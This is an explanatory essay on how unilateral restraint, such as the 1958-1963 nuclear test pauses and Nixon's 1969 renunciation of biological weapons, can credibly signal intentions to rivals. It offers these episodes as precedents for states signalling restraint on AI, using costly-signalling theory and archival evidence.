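# Unilateral environmental and arms restraint as precedents for credible signaling on AI

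## How restraint at home can persuade a rival abroad

A unilateral initiative is a restriction that a state places on itself without a treaty and without requiring another state to match it, though it may invite one to. In 1978, for example, the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and said the pause could last longer if the United States stopped too. Similar episodes include the nuclear test pauses of 1958 to 1963, the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the nuclear cuts that Washington and Moscow announced in 1991, and the test moratoria of the 1990s. A moratorium is a declared pause in an activity, which the state can usually end when it chooses.

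Governments considering strict rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have reason to study these episodes, because they may hope that a rule at home will convince a foreign rival that the danger is real, or that they do not mean to use the technology against that rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival.

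Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, point out that a state acting unilaterally can move faster than negotiators can and fit the measure to its own forces. But acting alone also means that no rival has promised to reciprocate, no inspection system has been agreed, and a state that restrained itself by a simple decision can reverse it just as easily. The state can partly make up for the missing inspections through demonstrative verification, which means showing others, without an agreed inspection system, that it has kept its promise.

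### Two kinds of sincerity

A government that announces a halt to a weapons programme can benefit even if it is insincere. If its rival relaxes in response, the government can press ahead in secret or wait for a better moment. If the rival refuses to relax, the government can present itself to the world as the peaceful party. A government with bad intentions would want either outcome at least as much as one with good intentions. Rivals know this, and Bidgood and Revill note that critics have dismissed several past proposals as attempts to "delude world public opinion". A plain declaration of good intentions should therefore do little to persuade a careful rival. It is cheap talk, meaning a statement or gesture so easy to make that sincere and insincere states would both make it.

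A rival can doubt a government's sincerity in two ways. It may doubt that the government really thinks the technology is dangerous, or it may suspect the government of seeking an advantage. An act of restraint can settle one doubt without settling the other. A government that forbids its own companies to sell a chemical, at real expense to them, very likely believes that the chemical does harm, but it might still expect those companies to get rich on the substitute. A government that pulls its missiles back from a border gives some evidence that it does not plan an attack, but no evidence that it now thinks missiles are more dangerous than before.

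A state's belief that a technology is dangerous can even make a rival more nervous, because a government that is sure of a weapon's power may want to be the only one to have it. If a state barred its public from using some class of AI system but left its army free to develop it, foreign analysts could reasonably conclude that the state took the danger seriously and worry more as a result.

How much a rival needs to trust the motives behind another country's restraint depends on the danger. If a product mainly harms the people who use it, a rival that becomes convinced of the hazard has enough reason to act, whatever it thinks of the other country's motives. A rival that fears falling behind also needs evidence that the other country's intentions are benign.

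### How much an act should change a rival's mind

A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's aims because a state with other aims would lose too much by copying it. Suppose a rival initially believes there is a 40% chance that the state sending the signal is sincere, and suppose sincere states restrain themselves 90% of the time.

Of 1,000 hypothetical governments in the sender's position, 400 are sincere and 600 are not. Of the sincere ones, 360 restrain themselves. If 60% of the insincere ones also restrain themselves for show, that adds another 360, so half of the 720 governments showing restraint are sincere. A rival that sees restraint should then raise its belief that the sender is sincere only from 40% to 50%. If just 10% of the insincere governments restrain themselves, that adds only 60, and the rival's belief should rise to 360 out of 420, or about 86%.

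Sincere governments behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often insincere governments also show restraint. Making sincere governments more likely to show restraint helps very little. If all 400 of them did, and 60% of the insincere governments still did too, a rival that saw restraint would be only about 53% confident that the government was sincere.

The two kinds of sincerity are separate, so an analyst has to do this calculation once for each. Suppose a government adopts an expensive ban on a chemical, and a rival starts out 40% confident that the government believes in the hazard and 40% confident that it means no harm. As before, 90% of sincere governments would adopt the ban. Only 10% of governments that doubted the hazard would adopt it, but 85% of governments with hostile aims would, since the ban does nothing to weaken their armies. The rival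 should then become about 86% confident that the government believes in the hazard, but its confidence that the government means no harm should rise only to about 41%.

The rates in these calculations are the rival's own estimates, which may be wrong. If its analysts think the sender had no further use for the product, they will assume that most impostors would have given it up too. A step that hurt the sender badly can therefore look easy to the rival.

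### Four kinds of cost

Costs can make a signal hard for an impostor to copy. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by incurring them immediately, for example by mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they go back on their word, for instance because voters punish leaders who break public commitments. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes these mechanisms by when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does afterward. These two distinctions give four possible mechanisms, and the paper calls the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

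| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | A state spends money to dismantle a stockpile |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A president makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | A state stops testing, and its weapon designers lose data every month |
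| Reducible | At once | Yes: it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | A state builds factories for a substitute chemical, which earn their money back only while the ban on the old one lasts |

Quek writes mainly about threats, so the examples have to be adapted to fit restraint. One of Quek's reducible costs is a bomb shelter, which costs money now but would reduce the harm from a later war, so a state that has built shelters can threaten war more believably. A signal of restraint has to reward the state for keeping the peace instead. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow, which it would recover if it honoured its commitment and forfeit if it didn't.

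Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's main example, the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country. The construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A test moratorium has very little sunk cost and consists almost entirely of installment costs. Quek points out that when a state is free to stop incurring these costs, its promise to continue is open to doubt, and it may have to tie its hands in some other way to make the promise believable. In the first month of a moratorium, a rival can observe only one month of forgone tests and a promise to forgo more.

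Spending a large sum persuades a rival only if it hurts impostors more than sincere states, or benefits them less. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs fail this test when AI might soon make one state far stronger than its rivals. An aggressive state would lose the same money as a restrained one but get more in return, because the trust it gained would give it time to become dominant. Tying hands and reducible costs look better in theory because they penalize the betrayal itself, but the penalty has to exceed whatever the state could gain by betrayal.

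Some scholars doubt that cost is what makes a signal believable. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurances, argues that cost cannot explain why officials believe some costly signals and not others. It proposes that officials look for leaders who have risked their own political position by giving up some control over domestic politics. The two explanations overlap when a signal is costly because it limits what the leader can do later. They differ when a secure leader spends a great deal of public money, which is costly but does not threaten the leader's position.

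### How large the step should be

The psychologist Charles Osgood developed a practical scheme for unilateral steps. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he argued at Harvard in October 1961 that the great powers' habit of responding to each other's moves had driven the arms build-up but also offered hope, because concessions by one side might prompt the other to make concessions too. He set out the scheme in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

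In GRIT, one side begins by announcing a small conciliatory step and inviting the other side to respond. It then carries out the step as promised. If the other side responds, the steps grow larger, and a summary by the Basel Peace Office gives détente as the outcome if all goes well. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, each step has to be small and reversible enough to leave the sender's security intact. The same article says that President Kennedy knew Osgood's book.

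The advance announcement lets the rival compare what the sender did with what it promised. One small step is weak evidence of sincerity, but a series of them might be stronger. If sincere states take each step 90% of the time and impostors 60% of the time, five steps in a row would raise the rival's belief that the sender is sincere from 40% to above 80%. This assumes that an impostor decides independently at each step. An impostor that plans to act sincere until the stakes are higher will take all five steps, and the rival will know little more after the fifth than it did after the first.

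The political scientist Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance, the effort to convince a rival that one's aims are not threatening, deals with hostile states that patiently pose as benign. He published it in 2000 and developed it in a 2005 book. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents a simple version in which two states each choose between restraint and competition. Any state gets 0 if both compete, and −1 if it restrains itself while the other competes. A benign state gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from taking advantage of a restrained rival. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Each state knows its own type but can only guess the other's.

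If two states meet just once, a benign state will restrain itself only when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be benign. Two benign states that each put the chance at 40% will therefore compete, and both will do worse than if they had shown restraint. Kydd proposes an earlier round with different stakes. If benign states restrain themselves in that round and hostile states do not, each side learns whether the other is benign before the choice that matters most.

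This works only if the stakes of the early round, *s*, fall within a certain range. Here the stakes of the later round are 1, and *p* is the probability that each state initially assigns to its rival being benign. A hostile state that copies a benign one loses *s* whichever rival it meets, because it either passes up a chance to exploit a benign rival or suffers a loss to a hostile one. In return, it has a chance *p* of fooling a benign rival in the later round, which is worth 2. It will therefore not copy if *s* is greater than 2*p*. A benign state gains *s* + 2 from restraint if its rival is benign and loses *s* if its rival is hostile. When *p* is below one half, it will take the risk as long as *s* is less than 2*p*/(1 − 2*p*).

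The upper limit is always above the lower one, so Kydd concluded that benign states can find a suitable first step however little they trust each other. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. At 20% trust, the early round must be worth between 0.40 and about 0.67 of the later one. At 10%, the limits are 0.20 and 0.25, and a government that slightly misjudged its rival would choose a step outside them. Offensive realists, scholars who hold that states must assume the worst of each other, argue that in practice a signal can almost never be believable without being too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes found partial support for both sides in laboratory tests.

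Osgood wanted steps that the sender could take back, to keep the sender safe. But in Kydd's theory, a step that gives up almost nothing is too small to persuade a rival, because a state only pretending to be trustworthy would gladly take it too. Bidgood and Revill are closer to Kydd. They advise a state that wants its rival to reciprocate to choose measures that require real sacrifice and are difficult to reverse.

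Restraint at home may avoid the upper limit altogether. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue this in "The Domestic Sources of International Trust". Domestic policies can reveal something about a state's intentions abroad without exposing that state to exploitation, according to the summary in Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. A ban on a hazardous product protects a country's own people whether or not a rival follows, so even a very distrustful government can adopt one. But the link to foreign policy is looser. Such a ban indicates intent only to the extent that governments that want it also tend to mean no harm abroad, and for many products there is no obvious reason why they should.

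### Reading the historical record

Archival evidence is needed to establish whether an act of restraint persuaded a rival. The first questions are what the state gave up and whether it still needed it. A state that pauses its tests just after finishing a long series has given up less than the announcement suggests. The next questions are how the rival's officials interpreted the act in their private records, whether the rival reciprocated (took a matching or comparable step, with or without a treaty), and what led to any later treaty.

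Persuasion, reciprocation and a treaty need separate evidence because each can occur without the others. A rival may be certain that the sender is sincere and still continue its own program because it thinks it needs the weapon. It may match the restraint while distrusting the sender completely, because its own public demands it or its budget is short. A treaty may follow years later for reasons unrelated to the original restraint, such as a new leader taking office or scientists finding a better way to detect violations.

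Bidgood and Revill's advice depends on what the state wants to achieve. If it wants to rebuild trust, it should raise its plan privately with the rival before announcing it, so that the rival does not mistake it for a propaganda stunt. If it wants the rival to reciprocate, a good time to act is when both sides are at a similar stage of modernizing their forces. If it wants a treaty, it should spell out what the measure covers, show publicly that it has carried it out, and prepare for negotiations. Bidgood and Revill draw these lessons from three American and Soviet cases, which they acknowledge limits how far the lessons generalize.

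Private records are better evidence than public replies of whether restraint persuaded a rival, because governments use public replies to advance their policies. A government that wants to keep testing has a reason to call its rival's pause propaganda even if its own experts take the pause seriously, and one that wants better relations has a reason to praise a gesture its experts distrust. Internal assessments are less exposed to this pressure because officials write them for colleagues who have to act on them.

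What officials say in public can differ greatly from what they think in private. When East Germany closed the border in Berlin in August 1961, senior American officials condemned it publicly. Declassified documents posted by the National Security Archive show that some of them, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, thought but did not say in their speeches that the Berlin Wall might stabilize East Germany and so ease the crisis over West Berlin.

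Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied the same crisis on a much larger scale. They processed more than 18,000 declassified documents from 1958 to 1963 and compared Soviet actions, public statements and private statements with the White House's evaluations of Soviet resolve. Actions influenced those evaluations most, and private statements influenced them more than public ones did. The second result is hard to reconcile with the simple theory, under which a private assurance ought to count as cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by making it. Katagiri and Min attribute the result to public statements being much noisier. The study is about resolve in a crisis, so it is only indirect evidence about reassurance, but it is a good reason to give a sender's public declarations less weight than its actions.

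Private records have faults too. Officials write memoranda to win arguments with each other, and governments choose which files to release. Min warns that historical case studies leave room for cherry-picking. That risk applies here, because a memorandum that calls a moratorium sincere is weak evidence if another agency in the same government dismissed it. Where the rival's files remain closed, researchers may know that it reciprocated but not why.

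## The nuclear test pauses of 1958 to 1963

American files from 1958 record in unusual detail how one government judged another's restraint. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and people around the world feared the fallout. In 1954 the American Bravo test, which exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That May, President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot", and complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents).

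### The Soviet halt of March 1958

On 24 March 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles proposed that Eisenhower announce a two-year halt to American nuclear tests, starting after that summer's series in the Pacific. Intelligence analysts expected Nikita Khrushchev to suspend Soviet testing within two or three days, and Dulles wanted the United States to announce first. His *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* records strong opposition from the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, and from two senior defence officials. One of the two officials, General Nathan Twining, thought allies might conclude that the Americans had become frightened. The group dropped the plan.

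The draft announcement attached to the memorandum stated that the president would see no early need for more tests after the summer series, that the country could do much of any later testing underground, and that fallout was not dangerous. American officials had therefore considered the same gesture with the same convenient timing, without believing fallout was dangerous. They knew from their own planning how little such an announcement could require a country to give up. About a week later, Dulles told reporters about the plan and said that the United States could not act merely for propaganda purposes, according to *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958) in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*.

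The Soviet Union announced its halt on 31 March. Khrushchev's message, as reported in a newspaper of the time (Papers Past, *End of Nuclear Tests*), gave the people's health as the reason and reserved the right to resume if other nuclear powers kept testing. Eisenhower (1958) attacked the timing in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* of 8 April. He wrote that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of "unprecedented intensity" and now promised in bold headlines not to test again, while adding in small type that it might do so if the United States carried out its long-announced series. If the United States went ahead, it would look like the aggressive party and Khrushchev would be free to test. Cancelling would mean giving up a series it had prepared, while the Soviet Union would give up nothing it needed soon.

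Officials said much the same in private. Dulles regarded the halt as the latest Soviet propaganda move, according to the *Summary of Print Volume III* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. On 7 April Eisenhower liked one idea for a counterproposal because it might "make Khrushchev squirm", according to the office's *Editorial Note* on the exchange.

On 26 April Dulles met a group of outside advisers and senior officials. The minutes, which Dulles enclosed with a letter to Eisenhower (1958), record no one suggesting that Moscow had stopped testing because it thought fallout was dangerous or because it meant the West no harm. Strauss called testing a false issue because, in his view, the danger was nuclear war. Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, predicted that the Soviet Union would never accept adequate inspection.

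Yet Dulles argued at this meeting for a suspension of 12 to 24 months. He said the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years unless it soon showed that it favoured reducing arms. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, added that a suspension made military sense because the United States would be ahead in warheads after the Pacific test series, code-named Hardtack. He also worried that Moscow, which led in missiles, would next propose to stop missile tests, and he thought prompt American action on nuclear tests would make this harder. Khrushchev's halt had influenced Washington through allied opinion, without persuading these officials that he was sincere.

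### From a one-sided halt to an informal pause

Eisenhower had proposed in his April letter that technical experts study how to monitor a halt, and Khrushchev agreed. The experts met in Geneva that summer. In July, during the conference, Eisenhower said he was inclined to let the Atomic Energy Commission add to Hardtack any further tests it really needed, because a political decision to stop was probably coming. Dulles's assistant Joseph Greene (1958) noted the remark in a *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*.

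On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to withhold US tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. All three powers hurried through more tests before the negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October, so Khrushchev's unilateral halt lasted only about six months. Soviet tests continued into the first days of the talks, as Eisenhower (1958) complained in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. That autumn, *Time* reported a theory that Dulles had passed on: Soviet scientists had learned at Geneva how far behind they were, and Moscow had lost interest in stopping.

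All three governments stopped testing after those last explosions. Their pause rested on separate declarations, without a treaty or inspectors, and lasted nearly three years. Pressure to resume grew as the months without test data went on. Some American officials also came to think that the pause gave the Soviet Union what it wanted, because it halted American testing without letting inspectors into Soviet territory.

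### Why outsiders could check one kind of halt and not the other

Wind carries radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere across borders, where other countries can collect it with aircraft. Instruments can also detect the explosion's pressure waves and radio pulse from great distances. If the explosion is deep underground and the rock holds, the debris stays trapped and outsiders can detect little except a tremor, which can look like an earthquake.

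The Geneva experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Within months the Pentagon disputed the underground figure. New measurements from Hardtack II, the American test series of that autumn, seemed to show that the system could detect 90% of underground tests only at 20 kilotons and above, so a government might be able to hide larger tests than the experts had thought. Burr and Montford write that this correction later proved mistaken, but it hardened the American demand for on-site inspections, and Soviet negotiators saw it as a ploy to avoid an agreement.

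*Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), an official American history from the LBJ Presidential Library, says a complete ban was impossible even in 1963 because of disagreement over verification. The United States held that seismic signals alone could not identify a significant number of events, while the Soviet Union held that each country's own instruments were enough.

The dispute eventually narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20, enough to sample 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. Suppose ten of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. With 20 inspections, they would have about a 90% chance of visiting at least one test site. With eight, a figure the Kennedy administration later treated as sufficient, the chance would be 58%. With the three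 that Khrushchev sometimes offered, it would be 27%. Inspectors would be much less likely to visit the site of a single secret test, which may explain why American critics of small quotas worried more about occasional cheating than about a whole clandestine programme.

Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which gave him a reason to refuse them even if he had no plans to cheat. He also told the British ambassador that the West wanted to bring in spies. This suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. A government hiding its weakness would have turned inspectors away whether or not it was also hiding tests, so Washington could infer little from the refusal about whether the Soviets were cheating.

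The negotiators came closest to an agreement in the spring of 1960. Both sides were ready to discuss a treaty banning all tests except underground ones that caused tremors below magnitude 4.75, and to add a separate moratorium on these. They still disagreed about how long that moratorium should last and how many inspections to allow. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and hopes of a settlement at that month's Paris summit disappeared.

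### The resumption of 1961

By 1961 neither side was firmly bound to the pause. Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, although he promised to give notice. When John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, pressed him to resume, and a panel of experts advised him to resume if the test-ban talks in Geneva made no timely progress. Khrushchev faced similar pressure from his military. On 30 August, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it began on 1 September.

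The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. The largest, in October, yielded 50 megatons, according to a history by the diplomatic training association ADST (2016). Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September and resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin defended the Soviet resumption by arguing that the United States was ahead in weapons and Moscow could not let it keep the advantage, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

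In an address of 2 March 1962, which the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared its tests for many months while its diplomats negotiated, and that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He was defending his own return to atmospheric testing and had reason to stress the deception. But a Soviet series of that size, begun two days after it was announced, is hard to explain without long preparation. Even after almost three years of Soviet restraint, an observer in the summer of 1961 could not have told whether the Soviet government meant to continue the pause or was preparing to end it.

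Kennedy also argued that a moratorium affected the two systems differently. In a free society, he said, the government could not keep first-rate scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories on alert while waiting for someone else to break a promise. If he was right, each month of a total pause hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union, and staying ready to respond would not solve the problem.

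McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, describes the moratorium as a success that turned into a failure. He traces its troubles to uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to test, and each side's wish to outdo the other in world opinion. American officials were still citing the moratorium when the Soviet Union announced another testing pause in 1985.

### Kennedy's promise of June 1963

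After 1961 Kennedy became more careful about what he offered. In January 1963, during test ban talks in Washington and New York, he postponed underground tests in Nevada. In the *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, he said the country would stay ready to test and had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium". The talks produced no agreement.

In his *American University Commencement* address on 10 June, Kennedy (1963) went further, promising that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. He offered the promise as proof of good faith and said it was no substitute for a binding treaty. The promise avoided both of the problems he had described the year before, because the United States could detect Soviet atmospheric tests without inspectors and its laboratories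 could keep their scientists busy with underground tests.

Kennedy gave up less than it seemed when he promised not to test in the atmosphere. The United States had finished its last atmospheric series on 3 November 1962, so he was extending a pause that had already lasted seven months. The Soviet Union had ended its own series that December. Still, Kennedy gave up something. In 1962 he had told Americans that the United States could test larger weapons only in the atmosphere, and that the Soviet Union had tested 30 weapons of a megaton or more against 20 American ones before the moratorium. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs still wanted energetic testing "in all environments".

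Kennedy also took a political risk. He and his speechwriter did not tell the Pentagon or the State Department about the speech until the last moment in case they tried to stop it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*, and one Ohio newspaper called it an "appeasement cue". This risk may have done more to earn Moscow's trust than the forgone tests, on the theory that officials trust leaders who endanger their own position at home.

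Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that Kennedy's American University speech of 10 June 1963 was the best by an American president since Roosevelt. Ten days after the speech, the American and Soviet governments agreed on a crisis hotline, and neither resumed atmospheric testing. In Moscow that July, Khrushchev ruled out any inspections but accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain initialled the text on 25 July and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

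### Did Kennedy's gesture produce the treaty?

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought these events supported GRIT, a strategy of making small, announced concessions that gradually grow. In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), he treated the speech as the first of many gestures that each side answered in kind. Most of them mattered more psychologically than militarily, since neither side gave up an option it might want later, but relations improved quickly. He attributed the slowdown that autumn to the approaching election year, objections from allies (above all West Germany), and fear in Washington that hopes were running too high. The Belfer Center article on GRIT also argues that Soviet reciprocation of Kennedy's halt led directly to the treaty, and it faults Etzioni for missing further steps under President Johnson.

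The order of events counts against the strongest version of this claim. Just before making his promise in the speech, Kennedy announced that Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to high-level talks in Moscow, so the promise cannot have prompted Khrushchev's agreement. The treaty's content was not new either. American negotiators had raised a ban limited to these three environments in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the negotiators in Moscow worked from an American and British draft of August 1962. In the two main changes to that draft, the Americans dropped an exception for peaceful explosions and the Soviet side, in exchange, accepted a right to withdraw.

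The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 partly explains why Khrushchev accepted a limited ban in July 1963 after rejecting one out of hand until late spring. Both he and Kennedy wrote at the end of the crisis of renewing their efforts on arms control, and that winter Khrushchev urged Kennedy to end nuclear tests "once and for all", in a letter that American University quotes in *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). But Khrushchev kept refusing a limited ban for months afterwards, while the two sides quarrelled over whether an American negotiator had offered two to four inspections or eight to ten. The crisis may have made both men want an agreement without settling which agreement they could reach.

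Protest over fallout explains why the treaty banned atmospheric tests, which directly addressed the public's fear, better than it explains when the treaty was signed. That fear had been strong since the mid-1950s. Kennedy seems to have shared some of it, since notes from an April 1962 meeting record that everyone but the president thought radiation in milk was no real problem. According to an essay in *The New York Review of Books*, public opinion alone probably would not have brought about the treaty. The essay gives more weight to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and to Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race and raise living standards at home.

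The Soviet quarrel with China fits the timing better. It came to a head in July 1963, when Khrushchev's government was holding talks with a Chinese delegation at about the same time as the test ban negotiations. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate on a highly emotional subject. Kennedy had his own reasons to want pressure on the Chinese nuclear programme, and neither leader had to trust the other to act on these motives.

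Etzioni's argument holds in a weaker form. Burr and Montford credit secret messages between the leaders, followed by the speech, with breaking the ice, and Khrushchev's praise is some evidence that the speech changed his view of Kennedy. But the speech contained much besides the testing promise, including an appeal to Americans to rethink their attitude to the Soviet Union, so nobody can say how much the promise contributed. Kennedy's January postponement was also a unilateral pause made during talks, but it did not change the Soviet position on inspections.

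The treaty was acceptable to both militaries because it permitted underground tests, as long as no radioactive debris left the testing state's territory. Moscow had earlier resisted exempting such tests, partly because it expected the West to have a technical advantage in them, James Goodby writes in a history for the Hoover Institution. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States continue testing and improve its own means of monitoring, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19. In August, the month of the signing, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing higher-yield underground tests. Underground testing continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

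## The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

The nuclear test pauses left every existing weapon in place. President Richard Nixon went further on 25 November 1969, when he gave up biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. He set no conditions, though he said he hoped other nations would follow. Less than two and a half years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons. By then the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme.

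### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

Nixon's formal order, published by the Office of the Historian as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced both lethal agents and incapacitating ones, meant to sicken people without killing them. It confined American work to defensive research, such as immunization, and required the Defense Department to propose how to dispose of the stocks. But scientists could still study "offensive aspects" of biological agents to learn what they had to defend against, and an outsider would have struggled to tell such studies from weapons work. According to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), Nixon also ended the programme on toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970.

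The United States kept its nuclear arsenal and about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. Nixon promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, but he wanted to be able to retaliate with them. He exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. He also promised to send the Senate the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and which the United States had never ratified.

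Nixon's advisers thought he was giving up very little. The National Security Council staff explained why in an October 1969 *Analytical Summary*, also published by the Office of the Historian. A small amount of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict or confine the effects. A country attacked with germs could not retaliate quickly with its own, because it would need time to notice the attack and its germs would need time to make the enemy ill. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". The stocks also decayed, and the government had already stopped replenishing them during its policy review. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported keeping only defensive research.

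The weapons worked, at least by the Army's own calculations. Bidgood and Revill write that extensive trials on land and at sea had raised confidence in them. Jonathan Tucker, who wrote "A Farewell to Germs" (2002), a history of Nixon's decision, explained the renunciation in *Biological warfare*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*. According to Tucker, American planners feared that poor countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb, and Nixon renounced them to spread the misleading message that they were not worth having.

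If Tucker is right, the United States had a reason to announce the renunciation even if it meant to cheat. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads benefits when others lack a cheap means of mass killing, whether or not it keeps some biological weapons itself. A Soviet analyst could therefore have believed that the United States wanted other countries to give up biological weapons and still doubted that it had given up its own.

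Nixon also took little political risk, whereas the risk Kennedy took in 1963 may have helped him earn Moscow's trust. The government faced criticism over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, open-air tests of nerve agent and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea, and 5,000 people had signed a scientists' petition for a policy review. Tucker found that Nixon treated biological weapons as a military and political matter, not an ethical one. Wampler records that the day after the announcement, Nixon had his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved as much.

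### How the United States showed that it had complied

In October 1969 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, warned of a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy and urged the government to publicize any renunciation widely. Kissinger told the British ambassador of the decision a day ahead, according to the Office of the Historian's list of documents on chemical and biological warfare. Bidgood and Revill found no sign that anyone had told Moscow in advance.

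The United States began destroying its biological weapons stocks in July 1971 and converted its weapons plants to other uses. It also published more of its research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site, and he accepted. No treaty yet required these steps, which gave other countries evidence that the United States was carrying out its renunciation. The arms control scholars Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers unquestionably had access to the published information about the destruction and conversion.

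Visitors to a converted plant can confirm that it no longer makes weapons, but they can't rule out the existence of other plants. Outsiders can detect an atmospheric nuclear test, whereas a laboratory can grow anthrax without releasing anything detectable. A Soviet officer could therefore accept all the American evidence and still suspect a hidden programme.

In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stockpile that included 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. They came too late to explain why Moscow decided to expand it, though they may have hardened Soviet suspicions afterwards. Wampler also cites a 1964 statement by a retired head of the American programme that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on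 Western Europe.

Publishing old weapons research may have helped to show that the United States had nothing to hide, but it also unintentionally gave Soviet engineers designs they could copy. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, reports that a Soviet germ bomblet closely resembled an American design described in declassified documents.

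### How the treaty came about

Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968 and presented a draft treaty in 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons, and many non-aligned countries agreed. In August 1970 American diplomats noticed signs of a change. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union submitted its own draft treaty, covering only biological weapons and toxins. A week later an official at the United Nations Office at Geneva (1971) wrote to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading critic of the American programme, that the Eastern countries had adopted the American and British view.

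Nixon's decision allowed the United States to support the treaty. The National Security Council staff had pointed out that the country could support the British draft only if it limited itself to defensive research. Once Nixon had chosen that option, a treaty would require the United States to give up almost nothing more. In a spring 1971 memorandum to Nixon, *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, Kissinger wrote that it was in the American interest to bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted alone.

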